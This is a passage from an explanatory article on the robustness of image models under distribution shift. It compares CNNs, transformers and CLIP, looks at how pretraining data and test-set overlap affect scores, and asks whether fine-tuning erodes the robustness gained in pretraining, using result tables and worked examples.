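| With all three changes | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |

The patches are the most interesting of the three changes because they made the network less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on shifted ones, so the gain can't be a by-product of better ordinary accuracy. Removing layers improved accuracy on both. When the network already had fewer layers, larger filters raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet by 1.5 points and lowered the corruption error by 2.1 points.

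The evidence for larger filters is weaker in networks that already had 16-pixel patches. In one such network, which also had fewer layers, larger filters raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet from 18.0% to 19.3% but slightly worsened the scores on the other three shifted test sets. If a wide view were the main source of robustness, larger filters should have helped more consistently.

With all the changes, each of the four CNNs beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests. The standard deviations across three training runs with different random seeds were at most 0.6 points. Among larger models using about four times the computation, three of the four CNNs beat DeiT-B on every shifted test, although these CNNs used a different training recipe.

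Wang's results also undercut the argument from distillation. Bai's group had found that a ResNet couldn't learn a transformer's robustness from its outputs. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result with their unmodified CNNs, but their modified CNNs were more robust than the transformer teacher. The modified CNNs had already been more robust than the transformer when trained without a teacher, so distillation explains little of their robustness. The failure of ordinary ResNets to learn from a transformer is a limit of the ResNet design that other CNNs don't share.

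The exception is ImageNet-A, on which the modified CNNs scored between 11.8% and 14.0% and DeiT-S scored 19.9%. When the input images were 320 pixels wide instead of 224, the CNNs scored 19.0% to 22.3% and DeiT-S scored 23.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller, which would explain why higher resolution helps. Self-attention may account for some of the remaining difference. The way ImageNet-A was made may also contribute, because its photographs were chosen to be ones that a particular network misclassified, and the modified CNNs are derived from that network.

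Self-attention is therefore unnecessary for robustness to corruptions, artwork, sketches and missing texture, at least at this scale. It could still be one of several ways to achieve that robustness. Neither group tested self-attention by itself, for example by adding it to the modified CNNs or by replacing it in a transformer and changing nothing else.

### Transformers also take shortcuts

If self-attention were enough to make a model robust, transformers should rely less on misleading features than CNNs do. Pinto and colleagues tested this by joining a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image. A zero always appeared with a car, for instance, and a one with a truck, so a network could learn the label from either half. They fine-tuned 13 pretrained CNNs and transformers on these images and then replaced one half at random.

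Replacing the photograph left accuracy at 99.6% or higher for every network but one, while replacing the digit brought all of them down to roughly 50%, the level expected from guessing. They had learned to classify by the digit, which was easier, and made little use of the photograph. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, at 95.7% with the photograph replaced and 52.8% with the digit replaced. Attention maps from a smaller transformer show the weights concentrating on the digit in later layers. Its self-attention could draw on the whole picture, but training did not require it to.

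Pinto and colleagues also measured how much models rely on backgrounds and texture. For backgrounds, they pasted objects onto scenes from the same class or from a random class and compared the models' accuracy on the two sets. For texture, they used pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

| Model | Type | Accuracy lost when the background is from a random class | Pictures classified by shape |
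|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 3.6 points | 35.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | CNN | 2.9 points | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 4.3 points | 30.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 4.0 points | 47.2% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 4.5 points | 27.0% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 4.5 points | 30.1% |

ConvNeXt is a family of CNNs from 2022 that adopts many of the transformer's design and training choices. Swin is a family of transformers that restricts attention to small windows, which shift from layer to layer. The ConvNeXt models relied least on backgrounds. On texture, the best model and the worst models were all transformers.

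### Larger models with more pretraining

The CNNs in Wang's main experiments were small and trained only on ordinary ImageNet. Pinto and colleagues compared larger models that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They left each family's own training recipe in place, because they wanted to compare every design at its best:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
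|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88M | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 87M | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196M | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 195M | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304M | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 47.1% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B on every test, including ImageNet-A, while ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L score nearly the same. The ConvNeXt models are also slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet, so their small leads under shift don't show that they have greater effective robustness. The table is better evidence that a CNN can be as robust as a transformer than that CNNs are inherently more robust.

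These comparisons cover designs from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show how self-attention compares with newer alternatives such as state-space models, which process patches in sequence and keep a running summary of them.

Differences within one architecture can also be larger than differences between architectures. ViT-L/16 got 47.1% on ImageNet-A in Pinto's experiments but 28.1% in Paul and Chen's, although both groups used versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The gap is 19 points, compared with 1.3 points between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

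## Does pretraining on more and more varied images make vision models robust?

Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images makes vision models much more accurate under many natural shifts. The kind of images seems to matter more than the captions or the training method. However, much of the gain on drawings and sketches comes from having such images in the pretraining data.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected this of the Instagram model but couldn't inspect its training images. Later researchers mostly studied CLIP, because they could retrain it on public data after adding or removing particular images.

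### How CLIP works

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web. For each picture, the model has to find the right text among 32,768 randomly chosen snippets, according to OpenAI's web page *CLIP*.

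Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and text $j$. The model's probability that they belong together is

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more the most similar text dominates. Training raises the probability of the matching text, which lowers the probability of all the others. A loss that compares matching pairs with non-matching ones in this way is a contrastive loss.

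The same formula gives a zero-shot classifier if the user replaces the captions with one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to the dog sentence, 0.2 to the wolf sentence and 0.1 to the toaster sentence. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier outputs "dog".

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without labelled examples, and it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. An earlier zero-shot model from 2016, which learned from 30 million Flickr photographs and their accompanying text, had reached only 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

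### How much more robust is CLIP?

OpenAI reports that CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. If an ordinary model lost 40 points on a shifted test, a 75% reduction would leave a loss of 10. The gain varies from test to test.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, the re-collected photographs, while CLIP models lose about 6 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*).

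The difference is larger on average over five shifted test sets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet). *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 54% for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and 30% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ordinary ImageNet, the CLIP model was slightly less accurate, at 66% against 70%. The CLIP model was also a vision transformer, so the two models differ in architecture as well as training data.

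In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model that got 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Based on the trend line for ordinary ImageNet models, one with about 68% accuracy on ImageNet should get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Do captions make the difference?

CLIP trains on far more images than an ordinary ImageNet model, and on different ones. It also learns from captions instead of class labels, uses a contrastive loss, and classifies with written class names. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences on robustness.

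To test captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and ImageNet labels. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags from there. They recovered text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures and called the result ImageNet-Captions. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text names the correct class for 94% of the pictures.

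The researchers then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the pictures and their labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets, so training on captions made the model no more robust than training on labels. Neither model was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

Captions did affect ordinary accuracy. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet with full captions and 50.5% with each caption replaced by a template containing only the class name. The classifier reached 48.7%. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder also raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

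The test is limited because these models are weak. The model trained on full captions got only 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and at such low accuracies a modest difference in robustness would be hard to see. The captions may also have been too poor to help. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 study by Xue and colleagues in which rich captions seemed to contribute to robustness. Fang's experiment is therefore better evidence about short Flickr texts than about detailed captions.

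A second experiment avoids some of these problems. It uses YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP models trained on this set are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started with an image encoder trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the pictures whose captions named exactly one class, and used that class as the label. They fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the remaining 1.7 million pictures.

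| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier had no text encoder and used captions for only 11% of the pictures, yet it came close to CLIP on both measures and had similar effective robustness. This suggests that text is mainly useful for making large and varied collections easy to label. The experiment doesn't show that a model can do without text altogether, because the classifier's labels still came from captions.

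### The loss, the prompts and zero-shot use

Contrastive training alone doesn't produce the robustness. Fang and colleagues tested several models trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and related methods, and found little or no effective robustness in any of them.

The loss does affect accuracy, though. OpenAI found a contrastive loss 4 to 10 times more efficient for zero-shot ImageNet classification than training the model to produce the caption. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained models on images and text without non-matching pairs. Their zero-shot classification was less accurate than CLIP's when trained on the Datacomp-L collection, but the two were nearly equal on the smaller CC12M. These results concern accuracy, so they don't contradict Fang's finding about robustness.

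The wording of the class descriptions also had little effect on robustness. In more than a hundred tests, Fang and colleagues changed the templates and class names, and sometimes surrounded a class name with random words. Some of these changes raised effective robustness, but only by making the model worse. Mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect, since random guessing does equally badly on every test.

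CLIP leads in effective robustness partly because it wasn't trained on ImageNet. When OpenAI trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy over seven robustness datasets didn't improve. OpenAI compares ordinary models to students who study for an exam using only past papers.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a similar comparison in their retraining experiments. They trained one CLIP model on LAION-200M, a public collection of 200 million web images with captions, and another on the same collection plus ImageNet's training images.

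| Test | LAION-200M | LAION-200M plus ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 54.2% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| ObjectNet | 44.8% | 44.0% |

The ImageNet pictures raised accuracy by 6.6 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but by less than 2 points on the other four tests. Effective robustness on those four must have fallen, because the trend predicts higher accuracy on them for a model that does better on ImageNet. This supports the objection by Shi and colleagues that ImageNet is an unfair ID test for models that never trained on it.

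### Which images a model trains on

If the images themselves are the main cause, different collections should produce different kinds of robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public sources:

| Source | Where the pictures come from | Size used |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
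| LAION | Pages from a general web crawl | 15 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock-photo site | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 selected Reddit forums | 12 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

No source of pretraining images was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. All six sources followed the same trend on ImageNet-V2. Wikipedia's pictures, though carefully selected, didn't consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

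The same thing happens at a much larger scale. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare OpenAI's CLIP with a reproduction trained on LAION-400M. Both models use the same image encoder design and about 400 million training images, and their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, at 63.4% and 62.9%. OpenAI's model scores higher on ImageNet-A (31.4% to 21.6%), but the LAION model scores higher on ImageNet-Sketch (49.4% to 42.3%). Small differences in training could contribute, but if one model were more robust in general, it would probably lead on both tests.

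Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The trend for these models lay between the trends for the separate sources, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. For example, if YFCC models got 10% on a shifted test and LAION models got 30% at the same ImageNet accuracy, the mixed models would get something in between, and changing the proportions would move them gradually towards one or the other.

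The researchers saw the same pattern when they used all 30 million pictures, so halving the better source doesn't explain it. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model also gave a result on the same trend as models trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore use two existing models to estimate the effect of mixing their training data, without training a third.

These findings are about effective robustness, so adding a second source can still raise accuracy on every test. A developer who doesn't know which shifts to expect may prefer a mixture that does fairly well on all of them. But adding images from new sources doesn't automatically make a model more robust to a given shift, and can make it less robust if the new images replace or dilute the ones that helped with that shift.

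### Amount or variety after fine-tuning

The experiments on CLIP tested models without fine-tuning. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked which properties of the pretraining data still matter after fine-tuning. They pretrained convolutional networks on different sets of images, then fine-tuned each on the 129,000 training photographs of iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset covering 182 animal species.

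Each network's score is its macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications into one number per species and then averages over the species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Effective robustness here uses F1 instead of accuracy.

| Pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images | About the same as no pretraining |
| 25,000 images | Clearly higher than no pretraining |
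| ImageNet with 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | Slightly lower than with all 1,000 |
| ImageNet with 5 broad classes | Lower still, but clearly higher than no pretraining |
| Only ImageNet's animals, or only its objects | Roughly the same for both |
| Four times as many classes, with the same total number of images | No change |
| More subclasses within each class | No change |
| Artificial fractal patterns | Lower than with photographs, but higher than no pretraining |

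The amount of pretraining data affected robustness most. The variety of images mattered surprisingly little, and pretraining only on objects helped models recognise animals almost as much as pretraining on animals did. Fine-grained labels helped somewhat. The kind of image could still matter more than the amount, since pretraining on photographs made models much more robust than pretraining on ten times as many fractals.

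This result can be true even though Taori and Miller found that changing the size of a training set moves models along the trend but not above it. They changed the amount of data for the task itself, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues kept the task data fixed and changed what the network had learned beforehand.

Ramanujan's results conflict with Nguyen's less than the two conclusions suggest. Ramanujan added variety mostly through more classes or subclasses of photographs, and also tested on photographs. Nguyen's sources differ in the style and setting of their pictures, and so do the tests on which those differences mattered. Adding dog breeds could easily do nothing for a model's accuracy on new camera traps, while adding drawings helps it recognise drawings. Each group would have to run its experiments on the other's tests to settle this. The iWildCam result also comes from a single shift,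 on which the trend lines fit less tightly than on ImageNet-V2.

### Were the test sets still out of distribution?

Drawings and sketches were a distribution shift for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but web collections contain many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

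CLIP was also more accurate on test images that resembled its training images. It classified 35% of sketches correctly if LAION contained nothing similar and up to 69% if LAION contained a duplicate. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because unusual sketches may be harder to recognise anyway.

To test the cause, the researchers removed similar images and retrained CLIP. They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing the outputs of an existing CLIP model. For each test picture $t_i$, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set $D_{\text{IN}}$ and removed every LAION picture $x$ that was closer still:

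$$s(t_i, x) > \max_{z \in D_{\text{IN}}} s(t_i, z).$$

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The researchers would then remove every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. After they did this for every sketch, the pruned collection was no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet was.

The starting dataset combined LAION-200M with ImageNet's training images, about 201 million images in all. LAION-200M is LAION-400M without its duplicates and near-duplicates, and removing those had lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

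| Images removed | Number | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 45.1% |
| Close to ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.9% | 50.3% | 72.4% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
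| Close to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 22.7% | 43.7% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

Removing the training images most similar to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. That is still about 30 points above the trend for ImageNet models, so near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

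Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that CLIP learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse. Their method removes a sketch of a dog from that data if it is similar to a test sketch of a dog, but leaves sketches of many other things. They also suggested that CLIP might learn from these remaining sketches what sketches look like in general, and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

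Their 2024 paper tests that possibility by removing the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 from the test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of the collection.

At least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set. The model in the researchers' previous experiment had also learned from many renditions. They had removed all images close to the six test sets from its training data, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions.

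Mayilvahanan and colleagues made two training sets from LAION-200M. LAION-Natural has 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition has 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because more than 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and several other sets were in the wrong category. A photograph in a test of drawings can make a model that only recognises photographs look better at recognising drawings than it is.

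CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural did significantly worse on renditions than CLIP's usual results would suggest. The researchers conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". Mistakes by the classifier that selected the natural images are unlikely to explain the result. About 5% of the images it accepted in a held-out sample were not natural, so LAION-Natural probably contains some drawings, and these would have helped the models on renditions.

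Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP recognises a drawn dog largely because its training data included drawings of other things as well as photographs of dogs. The training data must include the style of the test picture, but not a close copy of it. This generalisation is useful, though much weaker than recognising drawings after training only on photographs.

"Illusion" is too strong as a general verdict, because the models trained on one category did generalise to some extent to the other. It also doesn't fit the results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. LAION was no closer to these two sets than ImageNet was, and removing the images most similar to them barely changed CLIP's accuracy. CLIP's lead on these sets must come from something other than close matches, perhaps from training photographs with more varied poses and backgrounds.

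### What current scores can still show

Scores on these tests have risen a lot. The version of OpenAI's CLIP that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R, 31.4% on ImageNet-A and 44.1% on ObjectNet. The largest DINOv3 encoder, from 2025, scores about 22, 55 and 35 points higher, respectively. It learned without captions, which is further evidence that a model can do well on these tests without them.

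A high score on ImageNet-R now mainly shows that a model can recognise drawings and toys. Unless its developers exclude such images from pretraining, the score is a poor guide to how well the model would handle a style it has never seen. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are more informative, at least for models trained on LAION. When a company keeps its pretraining images private, outsiders cannot tell how closely those images resemble the test images.

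Another approach is to test models on pictures that are rare on the web. OpenAI did this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% of them right, while humans get 99.75%. The digits are also easy for very small networks trained on them, so CLIP probably did worse because its pretraining data contained few pictures like them.

*LAION-C* (2025) applies the same idea to corruptions. Blurred and noisy photographs are common online, so ImageNet-C may hardly be a shift for a model trained on web images. LAION-C instead uses distortions that are rare on the web, and the paper also tested students in a psychophysics laboratory. LAION-C is a better test of unfamiliar distortions than ImageNet-C as long as such images stay rare in training data. Its images are public, so future models may train on them.

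Current general-purpose models also lose accuracy when a visual task changes. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot results on 24 visual-reasoning tasks, which include counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 points |

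The models with higher ID accuracy have smaller gaps, as they would on an ordinary trend line, so the table is not evidence of effective robustness. "In-distribution" also has a looser meaning here than for a model trained on ImageNet, because these models did not train on the benchmark's examples. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the OOD puzzles are harder.

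## What does starting from pretrained weights add, and can fine-tuning undo it?

Pretrained weights speed up training, and they can make a model more robust on inputs that the new training data don't cover. Fine-tuning can undo part of that added robustness. Training the last layer first can limit this, as can averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and both methods take little extra compute.

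### Can training from scratch catch up?

In 2018, most object detectors started from ImageNet weights. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested whether they needed to. They trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on a standard dataset called COCO, starting either from ImageNet weights or from random ones. Average precision (AP) measures how well a network finds the objects and places boxes around them:

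| Training on COCO | AP from random weights | AP from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 pictures, 180,000 steps | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 118,000 pictures, 540,000 steps | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 pictures | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 pictures | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 pictures | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With at least 10,000 pictures and enough training, the networks that started from random weights caught up with the pretrained ones. Pretraining mostly saved time, except when there were very few pictures. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) similarly reports that pretraining made newer networks train about four times as fast on COCO, but that those pretrained on ImageNet's labels ended up with a lower AP than those that started from random weights.

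These are all ID results, because the test pictures also came from COCO. They don't show whether two networks with the same ID score are equally robust.

### Noisy labels, rare classes and attacks

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining has benefits that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. They pretrained CNNs on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10 or the similar, 100-class CIFAR-100.

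| Test | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels, error | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Severe class imbalance, error | 23.7% | 8.0% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial attack, accuracy | 45.8% | 57.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Calibration error | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |

For the first test, the researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, at eleven levels from none to all. The score is the area under the error curve, roughly the average error across those levels. A network trained long enough on wrong labels memorises them, and the pretrained networks had less time to do so because they needed only 10 passes through the data instead of 100. Pretraining also worked well with a method that uses a small set of trusted labels to correct for wrong ones. When 5% of the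 CIFAR-10 labels were trusted, adding pretraining cut that method's error from 14.0% to 7.2%.

In the imbalance test on CIFAR-10, the largest class had 5,000 training pictures and the smallest had 250, but every class counted equally in the score, which makes this a form of label shift. Pretraining lowered the error from 15.8% to 7.2% even at the mildest imbalance, so part of the gain is better ordinary accuracy. But going from the mildest to the most severe imbalance raised the error by 7.9 points for networks trained from scratch and by only 0.8 points for pretrained ones.

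All the networks in the table's row on attacks had adversarial training on CIFAR, and the pretrained ones had also faced attacks during pretraining. Pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness. The networks trained from scratch and the pretrained ones had almost the same accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (87.3% and 87.1%), so the 11.6-point gain under attack doesn't come from better ordinary accuracy.

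A well-calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Pretraining more than halved the calibration error on both datasets. This fits the reply to He's group, because two networks can be equally accurate while one is far more overconfident.

The pretrained networks had also been trained on over a million extra pictures, so these experiments don't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the additional data. Overlap between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classes doesn't explain most of the benefit, which remained when Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related ImageNet classes from pretraining. Without those classes, the error under label noise was 14.5%, and accuracy under attack fell by about one point in a smaller network. None of these tests changes the style, place or viewpoint of the pictures, so they provide little evidence about the natural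 shifts in ImageNet-R or *WILDS*.

### Medical scans

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) compare pretraining with training from scratch on three-dimensional medical scans. They pretrained a CNN and a vision transformer without labels on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources, by hiding parts of each scan and training the networks to fill them in.

One of their main tasks is segmentation, in which a model marks every point of a scan that belongs to, say, a tumour. The usual score is the Dice coefficient. If $A$ is the set of points the model marks and $B$ is the set an expert marks, then

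$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose the expert marks 100 points and the model marks 80, with 72 marked by both. The Dice coefficient is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80) = 0.8, or 80 Dice points out of 100. A perfect match scores 100, and no overlap scores zero.

Across 34 segmentation datasets, the pretrained CNN scored on average 1.9 Dice points higher than nnU-Net, a strong method that trains a network from scratch for each dataset. None of the earlier pretrained models in the comparison beat nnU-Net. This supports He's group in one respect, since pretraining does not guarantee an advantage over a well-designed network trained from scratch. For classifying whole scans, the pretrained transformer improved on training from scratch by 8.3 points of AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

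The 1.9-point gain is evidence of better segmentation in general. It doesn't measure robustness, because these 34 datasets don't include the seven that Harsy and colleagues chose for their distribution shift. The pretraining scans also came from many types of scanner, so they may include scanners that are absent from nnU-Net's training data.

### A two-weight example

The starting weights can affect robustness without affecting ID accuracy, as an example with only two weights shows. Suppose a model distinguishes sea turtles from tortoises by computing $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where a positive output means sea turtle. The feature $x_1$ is +1 for flippers and −1 for legs, and $x_2$ is +1 for a flat shell and −1 for a domed one. The correct output $y$ is +1 for a sea turtle and −1 for a tortoise. Every training photograph shows the animal from the front with the shell out of view, so $x_2$ is 0 throughout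 training.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the training error $L$ with respect to that weight. With squared error and $n$ photographs, the slope for the second weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w_1x_{i1} + w_2x_{i2} - y_i\right)x_{i2} = 0,$$

because every $x_{i2}$ is zero. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at its starting value.

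A new photograph shows a sea turtle from behind, with its flippers hidden and its flat shell visible, so $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. If pretraining set $w_2$ to 0.8, the output is 0.8, which is correct. If $w_2$ started at a random value of −0.1, the output is −0.1, and the model misclassifies the animal as a tortoise. Both models classify every photograph from the front correctly, so no ID test could distinguish them.

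The starting weights can also make no difference at all. Let $x_2$ now describe the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose it matches the animal in every training photograph. The feet are harder to judge, so $x_1$ is sometimes 2 and sometimes 0 for sea turtles, and −2 or 0 for tortoises. To give exactly the right output on every photograph, the weights must satisfy

$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 = 1.$$

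The only solution is $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any start. Suppose pretraining had produced the weights (1, 0), which ignore the background. For a sea turtle on a beach, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$, the pretrained model outputs 2, which is correct. After training to the optimum, it outputs −1, just like a model that started from random weights. Pretraining therefore cannot fix this kind of shift if fine-tuning converges.

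Large networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data, so the starting weights normally have some influence on which one fine-tuning reaches. Researchers have to measure how much robustness survives fine-tuning.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet or larger collections, and trained the same designs from random weights for comparison. The pretrained networks rose above the usual trend between ID and OOD accuracy, but their effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell back. The networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above the trend.

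A large ResNet pretrained on JFT had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The loss on ImageNet-V2 could explain why Taori's group, which tested models that had finished training, found so little benefit from extra data on that test.

A model can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy rises, as happened in these experiments. On the line from the earlier worked example, a model with 60% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of 35.6%. Suppose a model with that ID accuracy midway through fine-tuning has an OOD accuracy of 40%, which is 4.4 points above the line. If it ends fine-tuning with an ID accuracy of 80% and an OOD accuracy of 59.5%, it is exactly on the line. Its effective robustness has fallen to zero, even though its OOD accuracy has risen by 19.5 points.

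The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on more data. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test pictures were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison. At its peak, the best network got 10% of these right. The researchers looked through the 237 pictures it got right and found no pattern.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness during fine-tuning, and none worked. One possible explanation for the loss was that the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not raise its effective robustness, so retaining the old task is not enough. Changing the learning rate or training only the last layer also made little difference.

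### How fine-tuning distorts features

In the two-weight example, fine-tuning left the weight for the unseen shell at its pretrained value. But in a network with several layers, such a weight can become less useful even if it never changes. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how.

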